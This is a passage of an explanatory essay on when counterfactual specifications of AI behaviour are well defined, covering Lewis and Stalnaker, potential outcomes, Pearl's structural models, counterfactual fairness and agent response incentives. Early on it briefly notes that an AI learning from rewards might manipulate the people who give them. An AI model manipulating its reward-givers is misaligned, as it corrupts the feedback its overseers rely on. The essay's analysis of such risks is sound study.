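# When Counterfactual Specifications of AI Behaviour Are Well Defined

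## What counterfactual specifications are

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If she had caught the earlier train, she would have arrived on time." The "if" part, called the antecedent, names the supposed change. People use counterfactuals when they assign blame, learn from a mistake or ask whether a medicine worked. Some AI researchers also use them in counterfactual specifications, which are statements of desired AI behaviour that refer to what would have been true in a situation that did not occur.

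A bank may want its lending software to give each applicant the decision she would have received if she had been of another race. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines this requirement mathematically. An AI that learns from people's rewards might learn to influence those people, so its designers may tell it to pursue the reward those people would have given if nobody had switched it on. A system that advises a hospital about an unconscious patient may have to recommend the treatment the patient would have agreed to.

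Designers use counterfactual specifications to refer to a situation without some defect in the actual one. The actual decision may be prejudiced, the reward may result from manipulation, or the patient cannot answer. But nobody can observe the other situation. The bank has one applicant, with one race and one history, so it needs a rule for working out what would have happened to her if her race had been different. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have each produced such a rule, and which questions have answers depends on the rule used.

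### Closest possible worlds

Suppose someone holds a dry match and never strikes it. "Had I struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only if the room had oxygen, the match stayed dry and the wind was low. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that it is hard to say which background facts the speaker may hold fixed. She cannot hold fixed every fact except that she didn't strike the match, because one of those facts is that it didn't light. If she holds fixed only the facts that would still have been true had she struck it, she is using other counterfactuals to explain this one.

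Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 replaced the list of facts with a comparison between possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out this approach in detail. They rank possible worlds by how close they are to the actual one. "Had A been so, C would have been so" is then true when C holds at all of the closest worlds where A holds. The closest worlds where someone strikes the match still have oxygen in them, so the match lights. (Lewis's own wording is slightly more complicated, because he doubted that there is always a closest world.) If A holds at no possible world, the counterfactual counts as true whatever C is. A specification with an impossible antecedent therefore gives the software no guidance, because "the bank would have approved her" and "the bank would have refused her"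 both come out true.

This account depends on what "close" means. Lewis began with ordinary overall similarity, which he admitted is vague, and he thought counterfactuals were vague in the same way. Quine's example of Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War supports this view. It sounds right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb when the conversation is about his ruthlessness, and that he would have used catapults when it is about the weapons he knew.

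Kit Fine raised a different problem for overall similarity in 1975. He argued that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, even though a world in which a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the kinds of similarity that matter. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread violations of natural law, the second is to keep as much of history as possible exactly the same, and the third is to avoid even small violations. Approximate similarity in particular facts matters little or not at all. In effect, we keep history unchanged until shortly before the antecedent, allow a small violation of law to make the antecedent true, and then let the laws determine what follows.

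Even this ranking has known counterexamples. Someone declines a bet on heads, the coin then lands heads, and a friend remarks that she would have won. The remark seems true, but only if we hold fixed how the coin landed, which is a particular fact from after the moment of change. Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such cases.

Two possibilities can also be equally close to the actual world. Georges Bizet was French and Giuseppe Verdi was Italian. In 1950, Quine asked whether, if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi would have been French. Neither answer seems better, because changing one composer's nationality disturbs the world about as much as changing the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* traces the disagreement that followed. Lewis accepted the tie and concluded that neither statement is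 true, though Bizet might have been Italian and Verdi might have been French. Stalnaker defended conditional excluded middle, the principle that either C would have been so had A been so, or C would not have been so had A been so. On his view, our notion of closeness is indeterminate. Each way of making it precise breaks the tie and makes one of the two statements true, but nothing settles which way is correct. Shaffer (2016), in *What If Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, offers a purely epistemic explanation of the stand-off, without appealing to vagueness in the meaning of the words.

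The two classic views have much the same practical consequence for a specification. Suppose an AI is told to fill in Bizet's passport as it would have read if he had been Verdi's compatriot. Lewis's view gives the AI no answer to write down, and Stalnaker's gives it none until someone decides how to measure closeness.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians came to counterfactuals from medical trials and policy studies, and they require less. The framework associated with Donald Rubin starts with a unit (a particular person at a particular time) and a set of actions that could be applied to it. Each action has a potential outcome, which is the outcome the unit would have under that action, whether or not the action takes place. *Causality*, the opening chapter of Imbens and Rubin's textbook (2015), uses a headache as its example. Y(aspirin) is the state of your headache an hour after taking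 an aspirin, and Y(no aspirin) is its state an hour after not taking one. The causal effect of the aspirin on you is the comparison between the two.

You either take the aspirin or you do not, so you can observe at most one of the two outcomes. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It limits what we can learn about the effect, but the effect may still be well defined even though nobody can observe both outcomes. Researchers can estimate the average effect by giving aspirin to people at random and comparing the results of those who took it with the results of those who did not, though they still cannot tell whose headache the aspirin cured.

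Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, explains the framework as a card game. Nature deals each person two cards, one with "if you take the treatment" on the back and the other with "if you do not". Each card has either "cured" or "not cured" on its face. Both cards start face down, and the person turns over only the one whose condition comes true. Because each card already has exactly one result on its face, the framework implicitly assumes conditional excluded middle, which Stalnaker defends.

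Lewis's side has an argument against that, and the statistician Philip Dawid made a very similar one in 2000. Suppose the world is not deterministic and the treatment would have given this patient a 60% chance of recovery. Then it seems wrong to say either that she would have recovered or that she would not have, since both were possible and the only fact is the 60% chance. Lin shows that at least one well-known method does not need the assumption. The method estimates a treatment's average effect on people who would take it if offered it but not otherwise. This is reassuring for the study of populations, but it helps less with a specification about a single loan applicant, because the bank did not ask for an average over other people. If there is no single result that she would have had, the bank can have at most a probability for her.

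### Structural causal models

Computer scientists who write counterfactual specifications mostly use a third approach, the structural causal models developed by Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a set of equations that describe how each variable is produced from other variables and background factors. The background factors, usually written U, stand for everything that affects the variables but that the equations do not explain. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. To find what Y would have been had X been x, one replaces the equation for X with the constant x, keeps U as it was, and solves for Y.

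A small example shows the procedure. Let a student's test score follow the equation

Score = 60 + 8T + U

where T is 1 for a student who had tutoring and 0 for one who did not, and U collects whatever else about the student bears on the score, such as talent, sleep and luck on the day. A student without tutoring scored 65. What would she have scored with it? Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, divides the work into three steps.

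1. Abduction: use what happened to find the background factors. Since 65 = 60 + (8 × 0) + U, her U is 5.
2. Action: replace whatever determined T in her case with T = 1.
3. Prediction: solve the altered equations with her own U. The score is 60 + 8 + 5 = 73.

The first step makes this a statement about her. If U averages zero over all students, tutoring everyone would produce an average score of 68, which a randomised trial could confirm. The 73 also includes the five points by which she outscored the equation's prediction for an untutored student. It depends on the assumption that tutoring adds the same eight points for everyone, which the trial would not test.

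An intervention holds the background factors and the other mechanisms fixed, but lets everything downstream of the change respond to it. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives the example of a student named Joe, whose exam score depends on his homework and on his time in an after-school programme. Time in the programme also increases homework. Measured in standard deviations from the average, Joe is at 0.5 for the programme, 1 for homework and 1.5 for the exam. If he had doubled his homework, his score would have been 1.9 and his time in the programme would have stayed the same, because homework does not affect attendance. If he had instead doubled his time in the programme, his homework would have risen to 1.25 and his score to 1.95.

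The same point applies to the bank. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of a 27-year-old applicant with a 60% probability of receiving a loan. The question is whether that probability would have been the same had the applicant been a woman. Changing the gender entry in the file and rerunning the software will not answer this, because gender also influences other entries.

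Pearl considers the structural account an improvement on closeness between worlds because it rests on mechanisms and needs no prior judgement of similarity. It handles Nixon's button because the smallest change to the model that gets the button pressed does not include a broken circuit. The two accounts are more alike than this may suggest. Pearl also shows that the three steps can be read as shifting probability among possible worlds, provided that worlds with the same history count as equally similar. Someone still has to choose the variables and equations, and that choice involves much of what Lewis left to a vague notion of similarity.

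The procedure also does not cover every natural reading of "had she had tutoring". Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, consider a student who skipped a revision class and failed. They distinguish whether she would have passed had someone forced her to attend from whether she would have passed had she been seen to attend. Pearl's three steps address the forced case. If she attended unforced, she may have been keener all along, and then U should change too. Philosophers call this second kind of counterfactual backtracking, because it keeps the causal laws and explains the supposed change by different earlier conditions. For our tutored student, the forced reading gives 73, while the backtracking reading could give a higher number. The English sentence does not settle which reading is meant.

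Once a structural equation model is complete, though, it "assigns a definitive value to every conceivable counterfactual", as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell put it. If T instead stands for race, with 1 for one group and 0 for another, the arithmetic stays the same. The student in group 0 who scored 65 still has a U of 5, and she would have scored 73 had she been in group 1.

People disagree about whether that second 73 means anything. With tutoring, we can describe the situation in which she would have scored 73. Somebody enrols her in September, and her life up to then is unchanged. There is no such late and minor change for race, because race is an immutable attribute, meaning that no available action changes it while leaving the rest of the person's history as it was. We would have to either depart from actual history before she was born or alter her appearance overnight, which few people would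 call a change of race. Those who accept the second 73 think the equation already gives us what we need, while those who reject it think the equation has the form of a causal claim but not the content.

### Five conditions for a definite answer

The objections to the second 73 are of several kinds, which are easy to confuse. Five conditions distinguish them. When all five hold, a counterfactual specification has a definite answer that an AI could act on.

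1. *The antecedent names a definite change.* Imbens and Rubin give the case of a woman who got a good job because she went to college. Had she not gone, would she have joined the army or an artists' colony? Her job would have been different in each case, so "had she not gone to college" is only partly definite. They treat this as a matter of degree, and the cure is to say more exactly what would have taken the place of college. Some statisticians ask for more. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes a school of thought on which causal effects are well defined only for variables that somebody could, at least in principle, manipulate, and that excludes race and gender.

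2. *The subject is still the one the question was about.* The tutoring calculation carries the student's U across from the actual situation to the supposed one, and this is what entitles anybody to say that *she* would have scored 73. If the supposed change reaches back to her conception, it is no longer obvious that there is anyone to carry the 5 across to. The hospital faces a milder form of the same worry, since the patient who would have agreed to the treatment has to be recognisably this patient and not a better-informed stranger.

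3. *The change comes apart from what stays fixed.* Setting T to 1 leaves the 60, the 8 and the student's U alone. The general assumption that one can change a single variable in a causal model while the other mechanisms stay as they are goes by the name of modularity. It is reasonable for tutoring. For race it is contentious. The usual test for discrimination asks what would have happened had a person's race and only their race been different, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) sets that test against the widely held view that race is socially constructed and bound up with norms about wealth, location and education. If such things are part of what makes up a person's race, then U contains some of what T was meant to change. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) asks whether an effect of race has to hold all else equal in the first place.

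4. *There is one answer, or a definite distribution over answers.* Bizet and Verdi fail here if Lewis was right about them. More ordinary failures come from treatments that exist in several versions. Epidemiologists assume that each person has a single potential outcome under each exposure, and *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains how the assumption breaks down when one label covers versions that affect the same person differently. If one tutor would have added twelve points and another two, then "with tutoring" has no single score attached to it. Chance is less of a threat. A patient with a 60% chance of recovery has no definite outcome, but she has a definite probability, and a specification can make use of that. The definition that Kusner and colleagues gave of a fair decision compares distributions for this reason.

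5. *Evidence can establish the answer.* A quantity is identifiable when the available kind of data, together with stated assumptions, determines it. Many counterfactual quantities are not identifiable, and then the data may leave only a range. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) looked at COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. For one group of women with few earlier charges, the effect on the score of having been male lay somewhere between −0.06 and 0.31, so that even its direction remained open.

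When one of the first four conditions fails, there may be no fact of the matter. When only the fifth fails, there is a fact but we cannot discover it, as when someone takes an aspirin and wonders how the headache would have gone without it. A designer can respond to ignorance by collecting better data, stating stronger assumptions or having the system act cautiously within a range, but none of these helps if the question has no answer. The conditions can also trade off against one another. Redefining "race" as the name at the top of a CV makes the change definite and easy to test, but the resulting question is narrower than the one the bank began with.

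### Whether the answer is the right one to aim at

A specification can meet all five conditions and still be a poor instruction. Suppose a university accepts that the untutored student would have scored 73 with tutoring, but must still decide whether to judge her on that score or on her actual 65. If the university wants to make up for the fact that only richer families can pay for tutors, there is a case for the 73. If the course begins in a month and assumes that students already know the material, the 65 is the better guide. Refining the equation would not settle the choice, because it depends on what admissions are for.

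Each of the three specifications may be well defined without being a good standard to follow. Kusner and colleagues point out that their fairness requirement does not address how good the predictions are, so a bank that refuses every applicant satisfies it perfectly. The reward that people would have given if nobody had switched the AI on might be definite but rest on a mistake that the AI could have corrected. What a patient would have agreed to last year may be well documented but no longer fit her illness.

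A counterfactual specification can also have a worthwhile aim without being well defined. A hospital that wants to respect an unconscious patient's wishes is surely aiming at something worth having, but if she never formed a view that bears on the treatment, there may be nothing definite that she would have said about it.

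## The view that a causal model is enough

A student in group 0 scored 65, and by the equation Score = 60 + 8T + U she would have scored 73 had she been in group 1. Many computer scientists accept that answer. T changes from 0 to 1, her own U of 5 stays fixed so that the question is still about her, the other terms also stay the same, and the equation has only one solution. On this view, a written model meets the first four conditions for a definite answer, whatever T stands for, and the remaining task is the ordinary scientific one of finding out whether the model is right.

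### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Statisticians who reject the 73 often cite the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Judea Pearl answered them in a dispute about body weight. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman had argued that "the effect of obesity on mortality" has no clear meaning, because a person can reach the same body mass index by diet or by exercise, and the risk of death may differ between the two. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that they had confused a state with the means of bringing it about. The expression do(obesity = x) stands for a hypothetical minimal change that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else alone, including the bodily processes that respond to obesity. The effect of a diet is a different quantity, and a researcher may want to know both.

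One of Pearl's examples is a car tyre. By the ideal gas law, nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, and each of those changes has side effects. Drivers can still talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects a bumpy ride, as doctors do about the effects of blood pressure. Pearl's blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, gives the example of an engineer who can write earthquake damage as a function of intensity without asking how anyone would assign intensities to cities. For Pearl, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, so sex is a cause because height and hormone levels respond to it.

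The tyre is a good example partly because we can define pressure without mentioning any way of changing it. Pressure is the rate at which gas molecules transfer momentum to a wall, per unit area. The comparison applies to race only if someone can define race in a similar way, and some critics doubt that anyone can separate race from the social facts that appear in a model as its effects.

Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, goes on to a harder question. He grants that a quantity may be a definite property of a model and still tell us nothing about the world. (Whether the model has a prime number of variables is one such property.) So what do we learn from the effect of X on Y if nobody can set X? He gives three uses:

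- It limits what future interventions can achieve. If setting cholesterol to a lower level would barely lengthen life, no diet will lengthen life much by lowering cholesterol.
- It constrains the effects of interventions that people can already make. In a linear model where a diet changes cholesterol by a, and each unit of cholesterol changes life expectancy by b, the diet's effect is a × b. If b is close to zero, so is the diet's effect.
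- It can serve as a step in a calculation. Researchers can work out the effect of smoking on cancer by way of the effect of tar in the lungs, much as engineers use complex numbers to reach a real answer.

He adds that such effects can be tested indirectly. A model that includes them may also predict the result of a feasible experiment, and a wrong prediction counts against the whole model. Astronomers found Neptune in a similar way, through its pull on Uranus.

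Pearl means this account to cover race as well as cholesterol, but his worked examples concern things that some action can at least shift. Diet changes cholesterol, so *a* is not zero. The first two uses have little to apply to in the case of race, because no available action changes a person's race. The third use and the indirect tests still apply, so the effect of race has some empirical content, though less than the effect of cholesterol.

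Researchers on fairness usually defend treating race and sex as causes on the grounds that they need to do so to describe unfairness. The philosopher Clark Glymour and Madelyn R. Glymour defended the causal status of both attributes in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Kusner and colleagues cite it for the point that a plausible causal chain from race to an outcome allows people to claim that the unfairness is real. They therefore call it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes. If a woman complains that she was denied a loan because of prejudice, she implies that she would otherwise have got it. Anyone who finds that implication meaningless should offer another way to express her complaint. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019) agree in *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, and think the causal effects of immutable attributes are particularly useful in work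 on fairness.

Kusner and colleagues also suggest that an intervention on race might be shorthand for many changes that are more specific. Each might be possible on its own, but nobody could make them all together. Experiments that put random names on job applications make one of these changes by altering the race that an employer perceives.

In *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017) distinguish the claim that E is a cause of disease D from the claim that E raises the risk of D by 20%. They think it would be very strange to deny the first kind of claim about race or sex, but the second kind needs more care. Suppose someone says that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease had they been Afro-Caribbean. Readers have to agree, at least roughly, on what "had they been Afro-Caribbean" means,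 including whether the difference is there from conception and whether it includes different genes, and if so, which ones.

A counterfactual specification needs the size of the effect as well as its existence. If the gap between the groups were four points instead of eight, the student would have scored 69, which matters if the pass mark is 70. Pearl's supporters can answer that a modeller settles such details by choosing the variables and equations. This is reasonable, but it makes the score of 73 definite only relative to a model, and two careful modellers may choose differently.

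### The definition of counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues built their definition on structural causal models. In the notation for potential outcomes, a decision rule is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y, every x and a, and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. The terms are as follows.

- A is the protected attribute, such as race, and a is the value that this person actually has.
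- X is the other information on file about her, and x is what her file contains.
- Ŷ is the decision or prediction. The hat distinguishes it from Y, the outcome that the rule tries to predict, such as whether she will repay a loan.
- Ŷ(a′) is the decision she would receive after the intervention do(A = a′). The change in A first alters whatever in X depends on A, and the rule then works from the altered file.
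- The part after the vertical bar is the evidence about the actual person. It is the same on both sides because both sides concern her. Her real file is our evidence about her background factors U, which stay the same in the supposed situation.
- P stands for probability. A file seldom determines U exactly, so the decision she would have received may be uncertain too.

Suppose a college passes everyone who scores at least 70. Our student scored 65, so she fails. If she had been in group 1, she would have scored 73 and passed. Changing her group raises her probability of passing from 0 to 1, so the college's rule is not counterfactually fair, even though it doesn't use group membership.

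Now suppose the college passes everyone whose U is at least 4. Her U is 5 whichever group she is in, so she passes either way and the rule is fair. A cut-off of 6 would fail her either way and would be just as fair. The college has to work out U from the score and the group, so in practice it passes people in group 0 who score at least 64 and people in group 1 who score at least 72.

Many people would call that the unfair policy. Kusner and colleagues defend it with the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that looks only at car colour will overcharge members of that race, which introduces unfairness where there was none. If the insurer fits a linear model to both colour and race, the term for race cancels the part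 of the colour preference that comes from race, and what is left measures aggression.

The definition compares each person's result with the one she would have had in the other group, not with other people's results. For example, two students, one from each group, might both score 70. The student in group 0 has a U of 10 and passes, while the student in group 1 has a U of 2 and fails. Neither has a complaint under the definition, because each would have had the same result in the other group, though the student who failed may still object that someone with the same score passed.

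Kusner and colleagues considered a weaker test, which a rule passes if the overall rate of favourable decisions is the same under do(A = a) and do(A = a′). They rejected it because a rule could pass while discriminating strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half, since the two effects would cancel out in the average.

A simple way to satisfy the definition is to use a rule whose inputs are not descendants of A. The descendants of A are the variables that A affects, directly or through other variables. No chain of equations leads from A to any other variable, so replacing the equation for A while keeping U the same leaves those variables unchanged. The rule therefore has the same inputs in both situations and produces the same decision. The cut-off on U works because background factors have no causes within the model, so U is never a descendant of A. A rule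 can also satisfy the definition using descendants of A if their dependence on A cancels out, as it does when the insurer uses both colour and race.

This recipe appears to let a lender that protects only an applicant's own race use her mother's race freely, because a mother's race is not an effect of her daughter's. Kusner and colleagues reply that such a lender has protected too few attributes, since the list should normally include the causes of any attribute already on it.

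A more practical difficulty is that the recipe leaves a designer very little information to use. Madras and colleagues note that a person has attributes such as race from conception, so everything on her file comes later and may depend on them. A designer can discard whatever depends on the attribute. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* does this to check existing software, with marital status as the protected attribute. In its example, a married man with a doctorate has a 60% chance of a loan. To find his chance had he been divorced, the check drops his income and work experience, which depend on marital status in the model, and runs the software on the rest of the file. The result is again 60%, so the software passes. A designer can instead keep the dependent information and use it to estimate U, but this takes a more detailed model.

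When the file determines U exactly, a rule based on U also satisfies demographic parity, the requirement that decisions be statistically independent of the protected attribute. In the score example, U has the same distribution in both groups, so the same share of each group passes. If the file does not determine U exactly, the pass rates may differ.

### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from her entrance exam (LSAT) score and her earlier grade-point average (GPA). They believed that race and sex had affected all three, so no variable in the data was safe to use directly. They built two fair predictors instead.

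The first, called Fair K, assumes that each student has a level of knowledge, K, which nobody observes. Knowledge, race and sex together produce the GPA, the LSAT score and the first-year average. The researchers estimated each student's K from her record and predicted her first-year average from K alone. The second, Fair Add, works like the score example. It assumes equations of the form

GPA = b + (effect of race) + (effect of sex) + e

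where e is whatever race and sex do not explain. The researchers found e for the GPA and for the LSAT, and predicted from those two remainders. They compared both with a predictor that used everything and with one that simply left out race and sex. They fitted the predictors on 80% of the students and measured the error on the rest.

| Predictor | Information used | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
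| Full | LSAT, GPA, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Remainders of LSAT and GPA | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Meeting this definition of fairness therefore raised the error by about 5% or 6% over the full predictor. The researchers also checked the two ordinary predictors for unfairness. They assumed the knowledge model was true, generated students from it, and changed the students' race or sex. Changing race shifted the full predictor's forecasts and, to a lesser extent, the unaware predictor's. Changing sex made little difference to either, because the fitted model had only a weak link from sex to grades and test scores.

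Given the models, these figures show how much accuracy was lost by imposing the requirement, but they are not evidence that the models were right. The knowledge model assumes that K has the same distribution in every racial group, so it attributes the whole average difference between the groups to the effect of race. Kusner and colleagues meant to show how the method behaves on a finite sample when its assumptions hold, and they warned that the structural equations behind a counterfactual are in general impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable.

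### Response incentives

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, adopted the definition to ask when a system's objective rewards unfairness. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) starts from a structural causal model but leaves out the equation for one variable, the decision. The agent supplies that equation, which is called its policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

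A policy responds to a variable if an intervention on that variable would change the decision for at least one setting of the background factors. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. In the paper's example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and rewards it for accuracy. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. In this imagined population, race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the quality of the student's education, and that influences grades. Gender does not affect grades. An accurate model has to use the school, so its predictions depend on race, and race has a response incentive. Its predictions could also depend on gender, but that would not make them more accurate, so gender has no response incentive.

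A designer can often see this from the diagram alone. She deletes the arrow into the decision from each observation that doesn't help achieve the objective, then checks whether a directed path still leads from the attribute to the decision. Here the arrow from gender disappears, but the path from race through high school remains. If the university removes high school from the predictor's inputs, that path disappears too.

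A theorem links response incentives to fairness. In a model with a single decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive.

1. Suppose some optimal policy is counterfactually fair. It may choose at random between several decisions, but by fairness the decisions it might make are the same whether or not the attribute changes. Put all possible decisions in a fixed order, and let a new policy always take the earliest one that the old policy might have made. The new policy is also optimal, since an optimal policy randomises only between decisions that are equally good. It makes the same decision whether or not the attribute changes, so it does not respond to the attribute, and there is no response incentive.
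2. Suppose there is no response incentive. Then at least one optimal policy makes the same decision whatever happens to the attribute, and that policy is counterfactually fair.

When an attribute has a response incentive, the unfairness comes from the objective and the available information, not from poor training, so making the predictor more accurate will not remove it. The diagram does not show how strong the incentive is, and someone has to know the causal relations to draw it.

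Everitt and colleagues point out that a response incentive can also be desirable. Designers want a system to respond to its shutdown button. In the diagram, a button and a person's race are both variables, and intervening on either is the same mathematical operation. Anyone who applies the theorem to both therefore assumes that a causal model is enough. Somebody can press the button, and the meaning of "had the button been pressed" is clear. If "had she been of another race" has no clear meaning, the theorem is still true as mathematics, but it is unclear what a university can learn from it about race.

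### Whether a fair decision has to meet the definition

Even if Pearl is right and the counterfactuals are well defined, whether decisions ought to satisfy counterfactual fairness is a separate question. Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, argues that a decision can be fair without satisfying it. Suppose a transport department uses a test of driving ability to predict how many accidents an applicant will have, and decides on that basis whether to give her a driving licence. A severe visual impairment lowers driving ability, and it is a protected attribute because it is a disability. An applicant with such an impairment who failed would have had a better prediction without it, so the department's rule violates counterfactual fairness, even though the rule seems perfectly fair.

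Beigang argues that the definition rules out all differential treatment that a protected attribute explains, when only some of it is wrongful. The proposed replacement, causal relevance fairness, allows the attribute to affect the prediction, but by no more than it affects the outcome. The department may therefore take account of poor sight to the extent that poor sight causes accidents. A school still treats a student unfairly if it predicts terrible results because of her learning disability when the disability makes only a slight difference to her results. If the attribute has no effect on the outcome, the new requirement is equivalent to the old one.

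The driving case is convincing, but replacing counterfactual fairness with causal relevance fairness gives up something that Kusner and colleagues wanted. In one of their examples, prejudiced employers turn down qualified applicants of one race, who then have less income and default on loans more often. Race therefore affects default. Counterfactual fairness forbids the bank to act on that effect, whereas causal relevance fairness lets the bank act on all of it. Comparing the sizes of two effects does not distinguish this case from the driving case, even though the difference in default exists only because of the employers' prejudice, while bad eyesight would make driving dangerous even in a perfectly just society.

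Beigang may have missed the problem by assuming that ethnicity has no causal effect on reoffending. Beigang's reason is that ethnic differences in crime rates vanish when researchers control for socioeconomic factors. But the measure in the new definition includes effects that run through other variables. If ethnicity affects poverty and poverty affects crime, then ethnicity affects crime by that measure.

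A more flexible repair is for the designer to list the unfair causal paths from the attribute to the outcome. Kusner and colleagues include this version of their definition in the appendix to their paper. The test changes the attribute along the unfair paths only, and holds features that lie on none of them at their actual values. Their example is adapted from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women were admitted at a lower rate than men largely because they applied to more competitive courses. If the choice of course was the applicant's own, Kusner and colleagues consider that path acceptable. Any other effect of sex on the decision remains unfair. The transport department can likewise treat the path from eyesight through driving ability as acceptable, and its rule then passes.

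Whether a decision was unfair to someone can depend on which causal paths we count as unfair. Suppose that five points of the eight-point gap between our two groups come from students' choice of optional subjects, and three from examiners who mark group 0 more harshly. On the original definition, the student with 65 would have scored 73 in group 1 and passed. If we count only the examiners' path as unfair, we change only that path, and she would have scored 68 and still failed. The college's pass mark is then not unfair to her, although it is still unfair to a classmate with 68, who would have scored 71. The narrower question is also easier to picture, because we only have to imagine examiners who are mistaken about her group.

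The equations don't determine which routes belong on the list. Kusner and colleagues treat the choice of a course as an act of free will, which in their view overrides the cultural background that may have shaped it. Someone who thinks schools steer girls towards certain subjects would put the route through course choice on the list. Everitt and colleagues left a path-specific version of the theorem about incentives for later work.

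*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection, which also applies to path-specific versions. A college with a fixed number of places might want both well-prepared students and a diverse class. The people with a say in admissions disagree about how much weight to give each goal, but they agree that the college should take the best-prepared applicants within each group first. So any policy worth considering sets a bar for each group and admits those above it. The paper proves that, for almost every possible population, policies that satisfy counterfactual fairness or its path-specific relatives don't have this form, and there is another policy that everyone involved would prefer. In some circumstances, the only policy that satisfies the definition is to admit every applicant with the same probability.

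The difficulty arises because an applicant's file usually does not determine what it would have contained had she belonged to the other group. It might have put her above that group's bar or below it, so her counterfactual chance of admission is somewhere between 0 and 1. Her actual chance under a bar is exactly 0 or 1, but the definition requires the two chances to be equal. The score example avoids this problem because each score in group 0 corresponds to exactly one score in group 1, so a cut-off on U amounts to a bar of 64 for one group and 72 for the other. The problem would return if the eight-point difference varied unpredictably from person to person.

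One reply is that the theorem covers only people who judge a policy solely by who gets a place. Someone who also thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect a decision can deny that a policy is better in every respect if it admits a better-prepared and more diverse class by letting race affect decisions. This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it has to accept that the college will sometimes turn down a stronger applicant for a weaker one from the same group.

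Kusner and colleagues suggest another reply when they discuss business loans. A bank that lends fairly to women may lose money at first, because customers avoid women-owned businesses. If the loans help more of those businesses succeed, customers' attitudes may change, and the later gains could outweigh the early losses. A comparison of policies at a single moment leaves out such gains. Predicting whether they would occur requires a further causal model of how customers respond over time.

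## The view that the change must be possible to make

Pearl can calculate what the student in group 0 would have scored in group 1 without saying how anyone could have moved her there. Many statisticians object to this. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, summed up their view in a slogan he coined with Donald Rubin, "no causation without manipulation". On this view, only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment are causes, so Holland concluded that race and sex are not causes.

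### Holland's argument

The two potential outcomes that define a treatment's effect must belong to the same person, so it must be possible for that person either to have the treatment or to go without it. For example, a student without a tutor could have had one. Holland calls race and sex attributes, which can take a different value only if the person changes in some way and is no longer the same unit.

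Holland compares three explanations of a woman's good exam result. The claim that she did well because her teacher coached her is causal, since it implies that she would have done worse without the coaching. Holland is unsure about the claim that she did well because she studied, since studying was her own choice and an experimenter who prevented it would be testing something closer to coaching. He thinks the claim that she did well "because she is a woman" can only mean that women did better than men.

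The same reasoning rules out the student's 73. She has only a Y(0), which is 65, and students in group 1 have only a Y(1). Since nobody has both, the eight points are a difference between the groups, not an effect on any student.

This depends entirely on the claim that she could not have been in group 1. We never observe the score an untutored student would have had with tutoring either, but Holland accepts that it exists because she could have had a tutor. Marcellesi argues in *Is race a cause?* (2013) that Holland gives no good reason to treat race differently. Holland's reason is that race could not be a treatment in an experiment. But a potential outcome requires only a possible situation in which the person has a different race, and that can be possible even if no experiment could bring it about.

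Marcellesi also thinks the maxim excludes too much. Holland finds it hard to imagine a pupil's achievement at primary school as a treatment, so he denies that it can cause her choice of secondary school. Yet her results help determine which schools will admit her. Marcellesi concludes that some causes have no well-defined effect on an individual. That may be true, but it doesn't help the bank, which needs to know what decision this particular applicant would have received.

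### Three readings of the maxim

The maxim is stricter or looser depending on what "possible" means.

The strictest version of this view requires the change to be feasible now. Holland rejects this because practical and ethical obstacles can block an experiment that makes sense. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, gives the example of smoking. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but it is clear what the experiment would involve.

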